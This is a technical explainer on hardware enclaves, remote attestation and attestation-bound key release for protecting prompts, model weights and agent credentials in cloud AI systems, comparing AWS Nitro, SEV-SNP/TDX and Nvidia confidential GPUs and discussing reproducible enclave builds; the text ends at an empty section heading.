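# Hardware enclaves and attestation-bound key release in cloud AI systems: what attestation proves and what research designs still lack

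## What enclaves, attestation and attested key release are for

An enclave is an isolated environment on a computer where a program can run without the machine's operator being able to read its memory. Hardware-backed protection of this kind is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Several cloud providers rent out machines that have it, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version Nitro Enclaves. Such a machine can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded into the enclave. A key management service (KMS), which holds master keys and uses them under a written policy, can check that statement and release a secret only to approved code. Together, these parts let people who do not control a server decide which program on it may open their secrets.

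### Plaintext and promises

Encryption protects a prompt crossing the network and a log file on a disk, but a cloud AI model computes on decrypted text, so prompts, answers and the model's own weights are readable in the memory of somebody else's machine. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in their survey *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that a cloud provider can read all of this through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, whatever protections the application adds. The potential harm is greater with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out a task in many steps by calling outside tools. For those calls, an agent needs credentials (passwords, tokens or keys that let the holder act in a customer's name). A thief who steals a credential can move money or delete files, which is more than reading a stolen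 prompt.

Customers' usual protection against this is a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR). OpenRouter's documentation page *Zero Data Retention* defines it to mean that a provider "will not store your data for any period of time". OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many inference providers, the firms that run the models, and its privacy setting sends requests only to providers with such a policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls ZDR "a clear promise". An honest provider will keep that promise, but customers cannot check from outside whether a provider does, and the promise does not stop someone who breaks in and steals data.

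In 2026 the security company Dragos tested such promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, bait that raises an alarm when anyone uses it, and found three breached providers and cases where ZDR settings were ignored. Each prompt contained unique web links and working AWS keys to an empty account, so any use of a key showed which prompt somebody had read. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the campaign ran from July to November and that none of the three providers knew of the intrusion before Dragos told them, although the earliest dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and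 attempted to add users of their own.

On 22 November, OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from ZDR eligibility, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter removed some endpoints purely as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The company found no breach of its own systems. It did not name the three providers it dropped, and they may not be the same three that Dragos found breached.

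Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. The Chinese-language news digest *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that sellers on a resale market, where each request goes to the lowest bidder, could read and keep customers' prompts by switching on logging. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web links from more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention (ZDR) or no data collection. A request sent through an aggregator often passes through several forwarding layers, each with access to the full prompt and answer.

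Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that the dropped providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only inference that runs inside TEEs. Miller writes that its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. So having the right hardware guarantees very little by itself. Somebody has to check, before handing over anything secret, that the protection is on and that the expected program is running behind it, and the secret has to stay locked if the check fails.

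### From isolation to a released key

A TEE's first function is isolation. It protects data in use (in memory, while a program works on it), as distinct from data at rest (on a disk) and data in transit (on a network). According to a paper on confidential inference by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, even the kernel (the core of the operating system) cannot reach the TEE's memory, and the hardware disables debugging features, such as breakpoints and traces, that an administrator could otherwise use to watch or alter the program. Cryptographic methods can also compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, without trusted hardware. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at a hundred to ten thousand times, which makes these methods too slow for interactive use of large models.

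In AWS Nitro, the enclave is a locked-down virtual machine that AWS's hypervisor splits off from an ordinary one, called the parent instance. The enclave has no disk, login or network connection of its own. All its traffic goes through a local channel to the parent. The design treats the parent as untrusted, since it can delay, drop or repeat messages and read anything the enclave doesn't encrypt.

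A sealed box can hold any program, including one that copies every prompt to a stranger, and this is why isolation needs measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code, a short value of fixed length that changes completely if a single byte of the input changes. Nobody can feasibly construct a different program with the same hash. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, describe how a machine measures itself as it starts: each component hashes the next one before passing control to it. The machine keeps the results in platform configuration registers (PCRs), and it can add to a register but not freely overwrite it. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the rule is

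new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement of the next component)

so the final value depends on every component and on their order. Measuring differs from the better-known secure boot, which halts the machine when a component lacks a valid signature. A measured start halts nothing. It leaves a record, and somebody else decides what to do about it.

To send that record to a remote party, the machine produces an attestation document. It contains the measurements, optional data from the program in the enclave and usually a nonce, a fresh random number chosen by the requester, which prevents an attacker from passing off an old document as new. A signature covers the whole document, and the signing key leads back to a root of trust, which D'Onghia and Lioy define as a component that everyone assumes will behave as expected. The root of trust and all the other hardware and software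 that the security claim depends on form the trusted computing base (TCB). A valid signature shows what the machine loaded, but not that the program will behave well. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an unmeasured setting through which an insider at Meta could have run malicious code under a valid attestation.

RFC 9334, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document on remote attestation procedures (RATS), gave the parties to this exchange their usual names. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy, which includes the measurements it expects. The relying party acts on the result, for example by sending or withholding a secret. RFC 9334 also names an endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches for the attester's signing key, and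 a reference value provider, who supplies the expected measurements. These roles need not belong to separate machines. D'Onghia and Lioy note that the verifier and relying party may be the same, as when an app on a user's phone checks an AI service's attestation and then decides whether to send the prompt.

A key management service can fill both of those roles too. In attestation-bound key release, the owner of a master key attaches a policy that lets the service decrypt with it only if the request includes a valid attestation document and the approved measurements. A human administrator might stop checking, but the service gives no key to a program with the wrong measurement for as long as the policy stands.

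These technologies predate their use in AI. Computer makers first made measured start-up common with the Trusted Platform Module, a security component now found in millions of laptops. In 2015 Intel introduced SGX, which let its processors run parts of a single program in enclaves, and AWS opened Nitro Enclaves to customers in 2020. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP extended the protection to whole virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100 then did the same for the graphics processors on which large models run. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, the industry's name for these technologies, though only 18% had it in production and the other 57% were piloting or testing it. It is newer still among the leading AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white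 papers, and Miller reports that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

### The running example: a gateway that holds a customer's credential

Suppose a company runs a gateway on AWS, a program that sits between AI agents and the outside services they use. When an agent has to issue an invoice in a customer's accounting system, it sends the request to the gateway without a password. The gateway checks the request against the customer's rules, adds the customer's credential (an access token for the accounting system), and forwards the call. The language model never receives the token, so a hostile instruction hidden in a document the agent reads (prompt injection) cannot make the model print it. Such an instruction can still cause the agent to request a harmful invoice, which the gateway's rule check has to catch.

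The arrangement keeps credentials out of prompts, where Dragos's bait was so easy to steal, but it also gathers the tokens of many customers in one program. So the gateway runs in a Nitro enclave, and the requirement is that a customer's token opens only for the gateway code that a reviewer has read. Storage works in two layers. A data key D encrypts the token, and a master key M, which never leaves AWS KMS, encrypts D. The company stores two pieces of ciphertext:

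E(D, token) and E(M, D)

Both can be stored on the parent instance or in any database, because they are useless without M. The policy on M allows D to be decrypted only for an enclave whose measurement matches the reviewed gateway's.

### Who might try to get the token

The most ordinary adversary is an outside intruder who has broken into the parent instance and controls it completely, much like the attackers Dragos caught inside hosting companies. With an enclave, the intruder finds ciphertext instead of a token they could read from memory. Starting a second enclave with code that leaks the token does not help, because its measurement differs and KMS refuses the request. The intruder can still switch off the gateway. They can also send it forged requests in an agent's name, which is dangerous if the gateway does not verify who sent them.

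The gateway company's own staff are in a better position to attack. They write the code, run the build and may administer the AWS account, so an employee could get a malicious version approved or edit the policy on M without attacking the enclave itself. Trail of Bits took the same kind of adversary seriously at WhatsApp, where the insider would work for the operator, Meta. Protection against staff is only as good as the rules on who may change the approved measurement and who would notice a change.

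In the example, AWS makes the hypervisor that isolates the enclave, signs the attestation document and runs the KMS that checks it. A customer who distrusts AWS therefore gains little from a document signed by AWS. Other platforms place the root of trust with a chipmaker instead.

Someone with physical access to the server, such as a technician or a thief in the data centre, can attach equipment to the memory or the wiring, below the level that software controls. In a cloud, this person often works for the provider or one of its contractors, but the distinction between this person and the provider matters because a technician can act without the provider's approval.

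### The whole sequence

From source code to a working credential, the example runs through seven steps.

1. Build: the gateway company turns the source code into an enclave image, one file that holds the program and the small operating system it needs. Ideally a reviewer who repeats the build gets exactly the same bytes.
2. Measure: the build tool hashes the image and prints the PCR values. After the review, the administrator of the master key M writes the approved values into its policy.
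3. Launch: the parent instance starts the enclave from the image. The hypervisor measures what it actually loads, so a swapped file yields different values.
4. Attest: the gateway creates a fresh pair of keys inside the enclave, one public and one private, and obtains a signed attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
5. Check: the gateway sends the document and the encrypted data key, E(M, D), to KMS by way of the parent. KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the policy.
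6. Release: if they match, KMS decrypts D and encrypts it again, this time to the public key in the document. The parent passes on a reply that it cannot read. If they do not match, KMS sends back an error.
7. Use: the gateway recovers D with its private key, decrypts the token and keeps it in the enclave's memory. It adds the token to permitted calls, over encrypted connections that begin inside the enclave.

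The company does steps 1 and 2 once for each software version, and the enclave repeats steps 3 to 6 every time it starts. Step 7 happens on every call an agent makes, long after KMS has finished its checks.

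## Choosing the hardware and deciding whom to trust

The gateway in the running example needs processor cores, memory and a route to the network. A large language model also needs graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, together called AI accelerators, which some protected environments cannot use. AWS signs the attestation document for Nitro, while AMD or Intel signs it for confidential virtual machines (VMs), which the processor protects from the host. A designer therefore has to decide what must run inside the protected environment and whose signature to accept before writing any code.

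### Nitro Enclaves: no room for a GPU

To create an enclave, the hypervisor takes processor cores and memory from the parent instance and dedicates them to the enclave, which boots its own Linux kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* page, an enclave needs at least 64 MiB of memory, and the parent always keeps its first core. The enclave and parent communicate through a local virtual socket (vsock), and the enclave sends one byte over it to tell the parent that it has booted. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* lists a maximum of four enclaves per parent. Enclaves cannot communicate with each other, and they end when the parent stops.

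The hypervisor keeps everyone on the parent out of the enclave, including an administrator with root rights, but the enclave has no protection from the hypervisor itself. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* therefore assumes that the hypervisor behaves correctly. It also treats the inside of an enclave as a single trust zone, so that an attacker who takes over one component has taken over all of it. In the gateway, a flaw in the code that reads invoices could expose every customer's token, because the tokens sit in the same enclave.

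Recent processors encrypt the enclave's memory, but this adds only limited protection. AWS says on its confidential computing page that memory encryption is always on from the Graviton2, AMD Milan and Intel Ice Lake generations onwards. Only instances with AMD's SEV-SNP switched on use their own key, which suggests that elsewhere several virtual machines share one. Encryption with a shared key hinders a thief who removes a memory module, but it is the hypervisor that separates the enclave from its parent, by controlling which memory each machine can reach.

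The hypervisor also produces the attestation document. According to AWS's FAQ, the signer is the AWS Nitro Attestation PKI, a certificate hierarchy that AWS itself runs.

An enclave cannot use a GPU, because it gets only cores and memory from its parent. AWS's list of eligible parents can mislead on this point, since it excludes some GPU machines, such as the P6-B200, but not others, such as the P5. When a P5 starts an enclave, the GPUs stay on the parent's side, where the design assumes an attacker may be. To use them, the enclave would have to send prompts out in readable form. A model inside an enclave therefore runs on ordinary processor cores, which can work for a small model but is far too slow for a large one. The gateway needs no GPU, so this limit does not affect it.

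### Attested instances: bringing the GPU inside the boundary

AWS chose to bring enclave attestation to ordinary instances rather than add accelerators to enclaves. William Yap, an AWS product manager, explained why in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He said AI customers wanted GPUs, storage and fast networking, and an enclave with all of these would look more and more like an ordinary instance.

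The result is EC2 instance attestation (EC2 is AWS's service for renting out virtual machines). AWS (2025) released it in September 2025 for ordinary machines and those with GPUs or AI chips. The customer builds an attestable Amazon Machine Image (AMI), the disk image from which an instance starts, and the build produces a hash of everything in it. When the instance boots, a security module called NitroTPM measures what loads. The instance can then obtain a document much like an enclave's, also signed by AWS. The instance has the same hypervisor and memory encryption as any other Nitro machine. AWS's KMS can check documents from both Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM against its conditions for releasing a key.

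In April 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed Nvidia machines including the G5, P5, P6-B200 and P6-B300, along with machines using AWS's own accelerators, Inferentia (Inf1 and Inf2) and Trainium (Trn2 and Trn2u). By July, AWS had added the G7 and the P6e-GB200. Neither version of the list includes first-generation Trainium machines. AWS's newest GPU machines, the P7 series, became generally available on 1 December 2026, after both versions were published, so a buyer would need to check the current list for them (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). A large model can therefore run in an attested environment on AWS, but as a whole instance rather than an enclave.

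Treating an entire virtual machine as the TEE gives an attacker more to attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that this approach solves the accelerator problem, because the accelerator is already inside, but also brings in the operating system and every service running on it. The paper also warns that data travels from the processor to the GPU unencrypted unless the GPU has its own protection, and calls the approach "not airtight".

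An enclave also has no login or disk, whereas the owner of an attested instance has to remove the risks they bring. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing all interactive access, including only trusted software, blocking traffic with a firewall inside the instance, making storage read-only, and allowing only authenticated and logged commands. Yap advised against even installing the program that accepts remote logins. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* leaves this configuration to the customer, and NitroTPM measures an image accurately whether or not it is configured well.

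Leaving remote login open is a more serious risk because measurements describe the instance as it booted. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a later change shows up only if it persists and the instance restarts. If an administrator logs in an hour after start-up and replaces the running inference program, the instance can still present the approved measurements to KMS and receive the key.

### Confidential VMs: the cloud as a suspect

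AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine's data even from a hostile hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a hypervisor that can read and write any memory on the machine, pause or copy a virtual machine, and choose which physical memory the virtual machine uses.

The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. Data is readable inside the chip but leaves it only as ciphertext. The hypervisor never holds the key. Whenever the virtual machine pauses to let the hypervisor act, the chip also encrypts the registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on.

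With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still swap two encrypted pages of memory or restore an old one without decrypting anything, because it decides which physical page backs each address. If one page recorded which access tokens a customer had revoked, restoring last week's copy would make any token revoked since then valid again. SEV-SNP prevents this by having the processor check memory accesses against a Reverse Map Table. Swapping or restoring a page then causes a fault that the virtual machine can catch.

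The Secure Processor also measures the initial image and signs the attestation report, with no signature from the cloud provider. The processor derives its signing key from fuses that AMD sets in the chip during manufacture, and a verifier traces the signature to AMD's certificates.

Intel's TDX offers the same kind of protection, with Intel as the signer. Asad and colleagues say that such designs differ mostly in their names and in details of the firmware interface. Forough and colleagues note that both TDX and SEV-SNP suit companies that want to protect an existing service without changing it, but that both require a larger TCB than an enclave does. Neither protects against the customer's own administrators unless the image shuts them out, and the same is true of an attested AWS instance.

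AWS customers can get an attestation report with AMD's signature. Canonical's *Launch and attest AMD SEV-SNP instances with Ubuntu 24.04 on AWS* shows how to turn on SEV-SNP at launch and build the tool that requests the report. But the key-release conditions in AWS KMS cover attestation documents from Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM, not AMD reports, so a customer who wants to release keys based on an AMD report needs a different verifier.

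A confidential VM's protection does not extend beyond the CPU's own memory. SEV-SNP treats attached devices as untrusted, and Forough and colleagues explain that a CPU-based TEE can use a GPU but cannot protect the data in the GPU's memory. For a language model, that data includes the weights and the whole conversation.

### Nvidia's confidential mode, and two reports to check

Nvidia's H100 GPU has a TEE of its own. In the general design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, such an accelerator produces its own attestation and switches off its performance counters while it computes. A program in a confidential VM decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again for the GPU and passes it through a shared buffer. The GPU decrypts the prompt in private memory, computes the answer and encrypts it before sending it back, so a hypervisor that reads the buffer sees only ciphertext.

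Early versions have restrictions that matter for large models, the largest of which need many GPUs working together. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* allows only one GPU per confidential VM in single-GPU mode, which it describes as a limit of the implementation, not the idea. Profiling tools such as Nsight Systems do not work in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page for confidential containers, an early-access product that packages programs to run in confidential VMs, also lists support for only one GPU at a time, and only on hosts with AMD SEV-SNP. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis, so a design based on their paper still has to show that data is safe as it moves between GPUs.

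A system with two protected chips produces two signed reports, one from AMD or Intel about the virtual machine and one from Nvidia about the GPU. The relying party needs to know that both reports are genuine and that they describe the same system. Otherwise, a malicious host could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off and forward a genuine report from another GPU. Both signatures would pass, but the prompts would end up in unprotected memory.

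The virtual machine is in the best position to prevent this, because it holds one end of the connection to the GPU. A sound procedure runs as follows:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine's image, which includes the GPU driver and a program for checking the GPU.
2. That program sends the GPU a fresh nonce and receives a signed report.
3. It checks Nvidia's signature, the nonce, the firmware version and whether confidential mode is on.
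4. It confirms that the report comes from the same GPU that holds the other end of the encrypted channel.
5. Only then does it request the secret, with the processor's report attached.

A remote party who has reviewed the checking program can verify the processor's report alone, since the measurement in it identifies that program. One who wants to see the GPU's evidence directly can ask for both reports. The virtual machine then ties them together by placing a hash in the optional data field of its own report:

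optional data = H(nonce ‖ GPU report)

The processor's signature now covers the GPU's report, so neither can be replaced without the other. The remote party still depends on step 4, because only the program inside the enclave can identify the GPU it is communicating with.

A customer needs only one document to check the software on an attested AWS instance, because AWS vouches for the hypervisor that attaches the GPU. The check is simpler because the customer relies more on AWS's assurances.

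Confidential mode also costs speed. The GPU computes on readable data in its own memory, so most of the extra work should come from encrypting what passes between the two chips. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, sends 16 GB across once, when it loads. A prompt of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), sent as four-byte numbers, is only 8 kB. But the processor also exchanges commands and results with the GPU at every step of generating an answer, and protecting those exchanges adds some time d to a step that would otherwise take time t. The relative slowdown is

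overhead = d / t

If d, the delay added to each step, were one millisecond, a ten-millisecond step would slow down by 10% and a fifty-millisecond step by 2%. Larger models and larger batches (more requests processed together) make each step longer, so their percentage overhead should be smaller as long as d stays about the same. A percentage measured with one model, batch size and GPU therefore does not apply to other combinations. Forough and colleagues list GPU overhead at the scale of large language models as one of six open problems in the field.

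### AWS's case for its own signature

AWS defends signing for its own machines on the grounds that its staff have no means of reading a customer's memory. Dedicated cards handle networking, storage and management, which ran beside customers' programs in older designs, and the hypervisor has no shell or remote login. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that AWS authenticates and logs every administrative command, and that its service terms make the ban on operator access legally binding. In 2023 the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the architecture and affirmed AWS's claims.

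Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders may find restrictions like these hard to verify, and point to the outside review as the check in AWS's case. Such a review is evidence about the design, but it cannot establish which hypervisor a given server is running three years later. Attestation might establish that, but it also comes from AWS.

In 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which replaces part of this trust with mathematical proof. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes it as a small program beneath the hypervisor that controls the translation tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) says that the rest of the hypervisor must use the engine's narrow interface and cannot access customers' workloads directly. A bug elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore do much less harm.

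AWS's engineers wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a formal argument. It ran to about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues put it at about 330,000 in a 2026 conference paper. They proved that the engine does what its specification requires, always finishes its operations, and avoids runtime errors and unsafe uses of memory. They also proved two properties about isolation. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged. Confidentiality takes the form of noninterference: if two states of the system look the same to an observer, they still look the same after the engine acts. With s and t for the states and ≈ for "looks the same to the observer",

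if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t)

Two states that differ only in a customer's secret look the same to the observer at the start, so nothing the engine does can reveal the secret, except for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release.

The proof applies to Graviton5, AWS's own processor, and Saidi reports that the engine now runs on every Graviton5 instance. The proof covers the main requests for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, guest power management, several utility functions and part of fault handling. Chong and colleagues list the management of PCI devices (hardware on the machine's expansion bus) and virtual interrupt controllers as future work. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article by one of the team, explains that the proof relies on a written specification of the Graviton5 architecture,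 so a chip that departs from that specification could break the guarantee.

Those boundaries leave out most model inference, because GPUs normally attach as PCI devices, and AWS classes the P6-B200, for example, among its Intel and AMD machines. The gateway, however, could run on Graviton5. Its enclave is a virtual machine, so the isolation result plausibly applies to it, although Saidi describes the guarantees for virtual machines in general and does not discuss enclaves. A proof of memory isolation cannot show that AWS guards its attestation key, or that a particular server runs the version the engineers verified. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but this would help with the second problem only if they could also link that code to the running machine.

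Asad and colleagues argue generally for trusting the chipmaker over the cloud provider, because a provider's background checks and access audits are administrative controls that don't reduce the hypervisor's power over memory. Nitro offers more than administrative controls, since AWS has removed the tools for access as well as forbidding their use. But AWS could ship a hypervisor that restored those tools, and customers would have to rely on AWS to tell them. With SEV-SNP, by contrast, changing the hypervisor would not give it a key.

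The chipmaker's signature also has weaknesses. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP concentrates trust in one company, the chipmaker. They report that researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the secret behind attestation on first-generation chips, which let them forge attestation reports. SEV-SNP users must also still trust the cloud provider. The design protects against the company that runs the hypervisor, but only if whoever houses the machine doesn't attack the chip or its wiring, and in a public cloud that is usually the same company.

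The choice also depends on where the master key is kept. A customer who picks SEV-SNP to avoid trusting AWS, but keeps the key in AWS KMS, still has to trust AWS. The gateway company already relies on AWS KMS, so using a Nitro enclave doesn't require it to trust anyone new, and locking out the company's own administrators takes less configuration with Nitro than with any of the alternatives. A model owner who thinks the cloud provider might steal the model should prefer a confidential VM with a confidential GPU, and keep the key outside that provider.

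### Matching adversaries to platforms

The table applies to a correctly configured platform and a relying party that checks every report. If a party is marked "trusted", the platform offers no technical defence against it.

| Adversary | Nitro enclave | AWS instance with NitroTPM | SEV-SNP or TDX confidential VM | Confidential VM with Nvidia GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the parent instance | Hypervisor keeps them out | No parent; an intruder in the instance reaches the data | No parent; an intruder in the VM reaches the data | No parent; an intruder in the VM reaches the data |
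| Customer's own administrators | No login exists | Kept out only if the image removes all access | Kept out only if the image removes all access | Kept out only if the image removes all access |
| Malicious or compromised hypervisor | Trusted | Trusted | Processor keeps it out of the VM's memory, but not out of an ordinary GPU | Both chips keep it out |
| Signer of the attestation | AWS, trusted | AWS, trusted | AMD or Intel, trusted | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia, all trusted |
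| Person with physical access to the running server | Memory encryption on recent processors gives partial protection | Same as for an enclave; GPU memory depends on AWS's controls | Encryption helps, but AMD excludes invasive attacks | Encryption helps, but invasive attacks remain a risk |
| Can a large model run inside on GPUs? | No | Yes, on listed machines | Not with GPU memory protected | Yes, within the limits on GPU numbers |

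## Building an enclave image that others can check

The gateway company starts from a Docker image, a common type of package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. As AWS's *Building an enclave image file* explains, the command-line tool nitro-cli converts this package into an enclave image file (EIF) and prints the measurements. The conversion takes one command, but it is much harder to let an outsider confirm that the measurements belong to the source code the company showed them.

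### What the file contains

An EIF has a header followed by sections. According to AWS's *Enclave Image File (EIF) Specification* (2024), an image made with nitro-cli contains:

- a Linux kernel
- a command line, the text of start-up options for that kernel
- a bootstrap ramdisk, which is the same for every application. A ramdisk is an archive of files that the kernel unpacks into memory. This one holds init, the first program to run, and the driver for the Nitro Secure Module (NSM), the device through which the enclave requests its attestation document
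- an application ramdisk with the files from the Docker image, the command that starts the program and its environment variables
- metadata about the build, such as the time and the version of the tool
- optionally, a signature over PCR0 and the signer's certificate.

The hypervisor copies the kernel and ramdisks from the image file straight into the enclave's memory. Everything the enclave has when it starts comes from this file, and the measurements don't cover anything the gateway downloads later. The file's header includes a checksum, but an attacker who alters the file can recompute it. The parent instance can also read the whole file, so a password in an environment variable would be exposed before the enclave started.

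Images for AI agents can be large. The one in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) contains Node.js, Python and other system libraries as well as the agent, and a reviewer has to account for all of it.

### Six measurements

Nitro uses the hash function SHA-384, whose output is 48 bytes long. Trail of Bits worked out the formulas for the image's own registers from AWS's published code, and AWS's specification later gave the same ones. With H for SHA-384, Z for 48 zero bytes and ‖ for joining:

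PCR0 = H(Z ‖ H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ bootstrap ramdisk ‖ application ramdisk))

PCR1 = H(Z ‖ H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ bootstrap ramdisk))

PCR2 = H(Z ‖ H(application ramdisk))

PCR8 = H(Z ‖ H(signing certificate))

Two more registers describe the parent instance. Its role is the identity that gives it permissions in the AWS account, and its instance ID is the serial name AWS assigns to that one virtual machine:

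PCR3 = H(Z ‖ resource name of the role)

PCR4 = H(Z ‖ instance ID)

The zero bytes are the old value in the usual register rule, since every register starts as 48 zeros.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* works through PCR3 for a role with this resource name:

arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver

The name is 40 characters long, so the input to SHA-384 is 48 zero bytes and then those 40 bytes, 88 in all. The result, in hexadecimal, is

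78fce75db17cd4e0a3fb8dad3ad128ca5e77edbb2b2c7f75329dccd99aa5f6ef4fc1f1a452e315b9e98f9e312e6921e6

Anyone can repeat this with a few lines of Python, but it is easy to get wrong. Leaving out the zeros changes the hash, and so does the invisible line break that many command-line tools add to the end of a text. No enclave will match the wrong hash, even though it looks as plausible as the right one.

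The build prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, and PCR8 if the company signs the image. The company can calculate PCR3 as soon as it has chosen the role, but it can calculate PCR4 only after the instance exists.

### What a change does to each register

The table assumes that everything else stays identical, byte for byte.

| Change | Registers that change |
|---|---|
| One line of gateway code that alters the compiled program | PCR0, PCR2 |
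| An environment variable in the Docker image | PCR0, PCR2 |
| A newer kernel or init program | PCR0, PCR1 |
| A different role on the parent | PCR3 |
| A replacement parent with the same role | PCR4 |
| A new signing certificate | PCR8 |
| The build time recorded in the metadata | None |

In AWS's sample output, signing the "hello world" image adds PCR8 and leaves the values of PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 unchanged.

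The table also helps trace a mismatch. If two people build the same source and only PCR0 and PCR2 differ, they should compare the application files. If PCR1 differs as well, they probably used different versions of nitro-cli, which supplies the kernel and init. They may also have built for different processors. For the same source, AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* lists one PCR0 for Intel and AMD machines and another for Arm machines, so a company that runs its gateway on both kinds of machine has to approve both values.

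### From a hash back to the source code

Suppose the company tells a customer that the gateway's PCR0 begins with fac540c3. A valid attestation document with that value shows that the enclave started from one particular image, but the customer cannot recover the program from the hash. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that the customer can tell that the software is fixed, but not which software it is. In *Remote attestations are useless without reproducible builds*, Brousseau concedes in a footnote that the title is a little too strong, because a hash alone still reveals when somebody deploys new software. Brousseau's employer, Turnkey, runs its own services in Nitro enclaves and sponsors tools for building them reproducibly.

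The hash is meaningful only if the customer or an auditor reads the source code, builds the image from it and gets the same PCR0. A single differing byte changes the hash, and ordinary builds of the same source often differ. Compilers write the date or the name of the build folder into their output, file systems list files in different orders, and a library may have been updated between builds. A reproducible build removes these differences.

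AWS's walkthrough builds a reproducible enclave image for a cryptography library. It identifies the base Docker image by its hash instead of the label "latest", fixes the version of every library it installs, and uses a build tool, Kaniko, that sets timestamps to zero. It then runs nitro-cli 1.4.2 inside another fixed container and prints the PCR values that anyone repeating the build should get. Imamura (2026) writes in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* that the standard nitro-cli pipeline is generally not reproducible. Both accounts can be true, because the standard commands don't guarantee matching PCR values without this preparation.

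Imamura used Nix, a build system that identifies every input by its hash, and a tool from the British bank Monzo that assembles EIFs. Two small Nitro enclaves each rebuilt the other's image from its build definition and got the same PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 as the original build. This took about seven seconds, which covers packing components that were already in the enclave. Compiling a real gateway and all its libraries would take longer.

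Few TEE projects publish enough for others to reproduce their enclave images. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 projects on Intel's and AMD's technologies, though not on Nitro. Only 27 supplied both source code and a measurement or finished program to compare it with. The researchers reproduced seven of these from public instructions and three more with unpublished details from the developers, which leaves 91% of the 115 unreproducible. Microsoft's CCF framework matched only after its developers disclosed the folder path on their build server. Enclave versions of MongoDB and Nginx could never match, because every build generated a new certificate and put it inside the measured image. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Nix or similar tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identified build system.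 These numbers are small, and careful teams may be more likely to choose such tools. Still, better documentation would have fixed most of the obstacles that the researchers could identify, and ten of the 12 developers they interviewed had not made reproducibility a priority.

A company that keeps its source private needs another route. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a build program that itself runs in a TEE. It hashes the source S and the build configuration C, compiles the code, measures the result as m, and obtains an attestation report that covers

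H(H(S), H(C), m)

The report proves that source with the hash H(S) produced an image with measurement m. An outsider still doesn't know what the source does, but an auditor who has read it in confidence can publish their findings with H(S). The report then links the audit to the running enclave. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system that lets the company check the builder's attestation before sending any source code. The outsider has to trust the builder's hardware as well as the gateway's. Imamura points out that a builder on AMD's SEV-SNP would add AMD to the parties a Nitro customer relies on.

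### AWS's own ingredients

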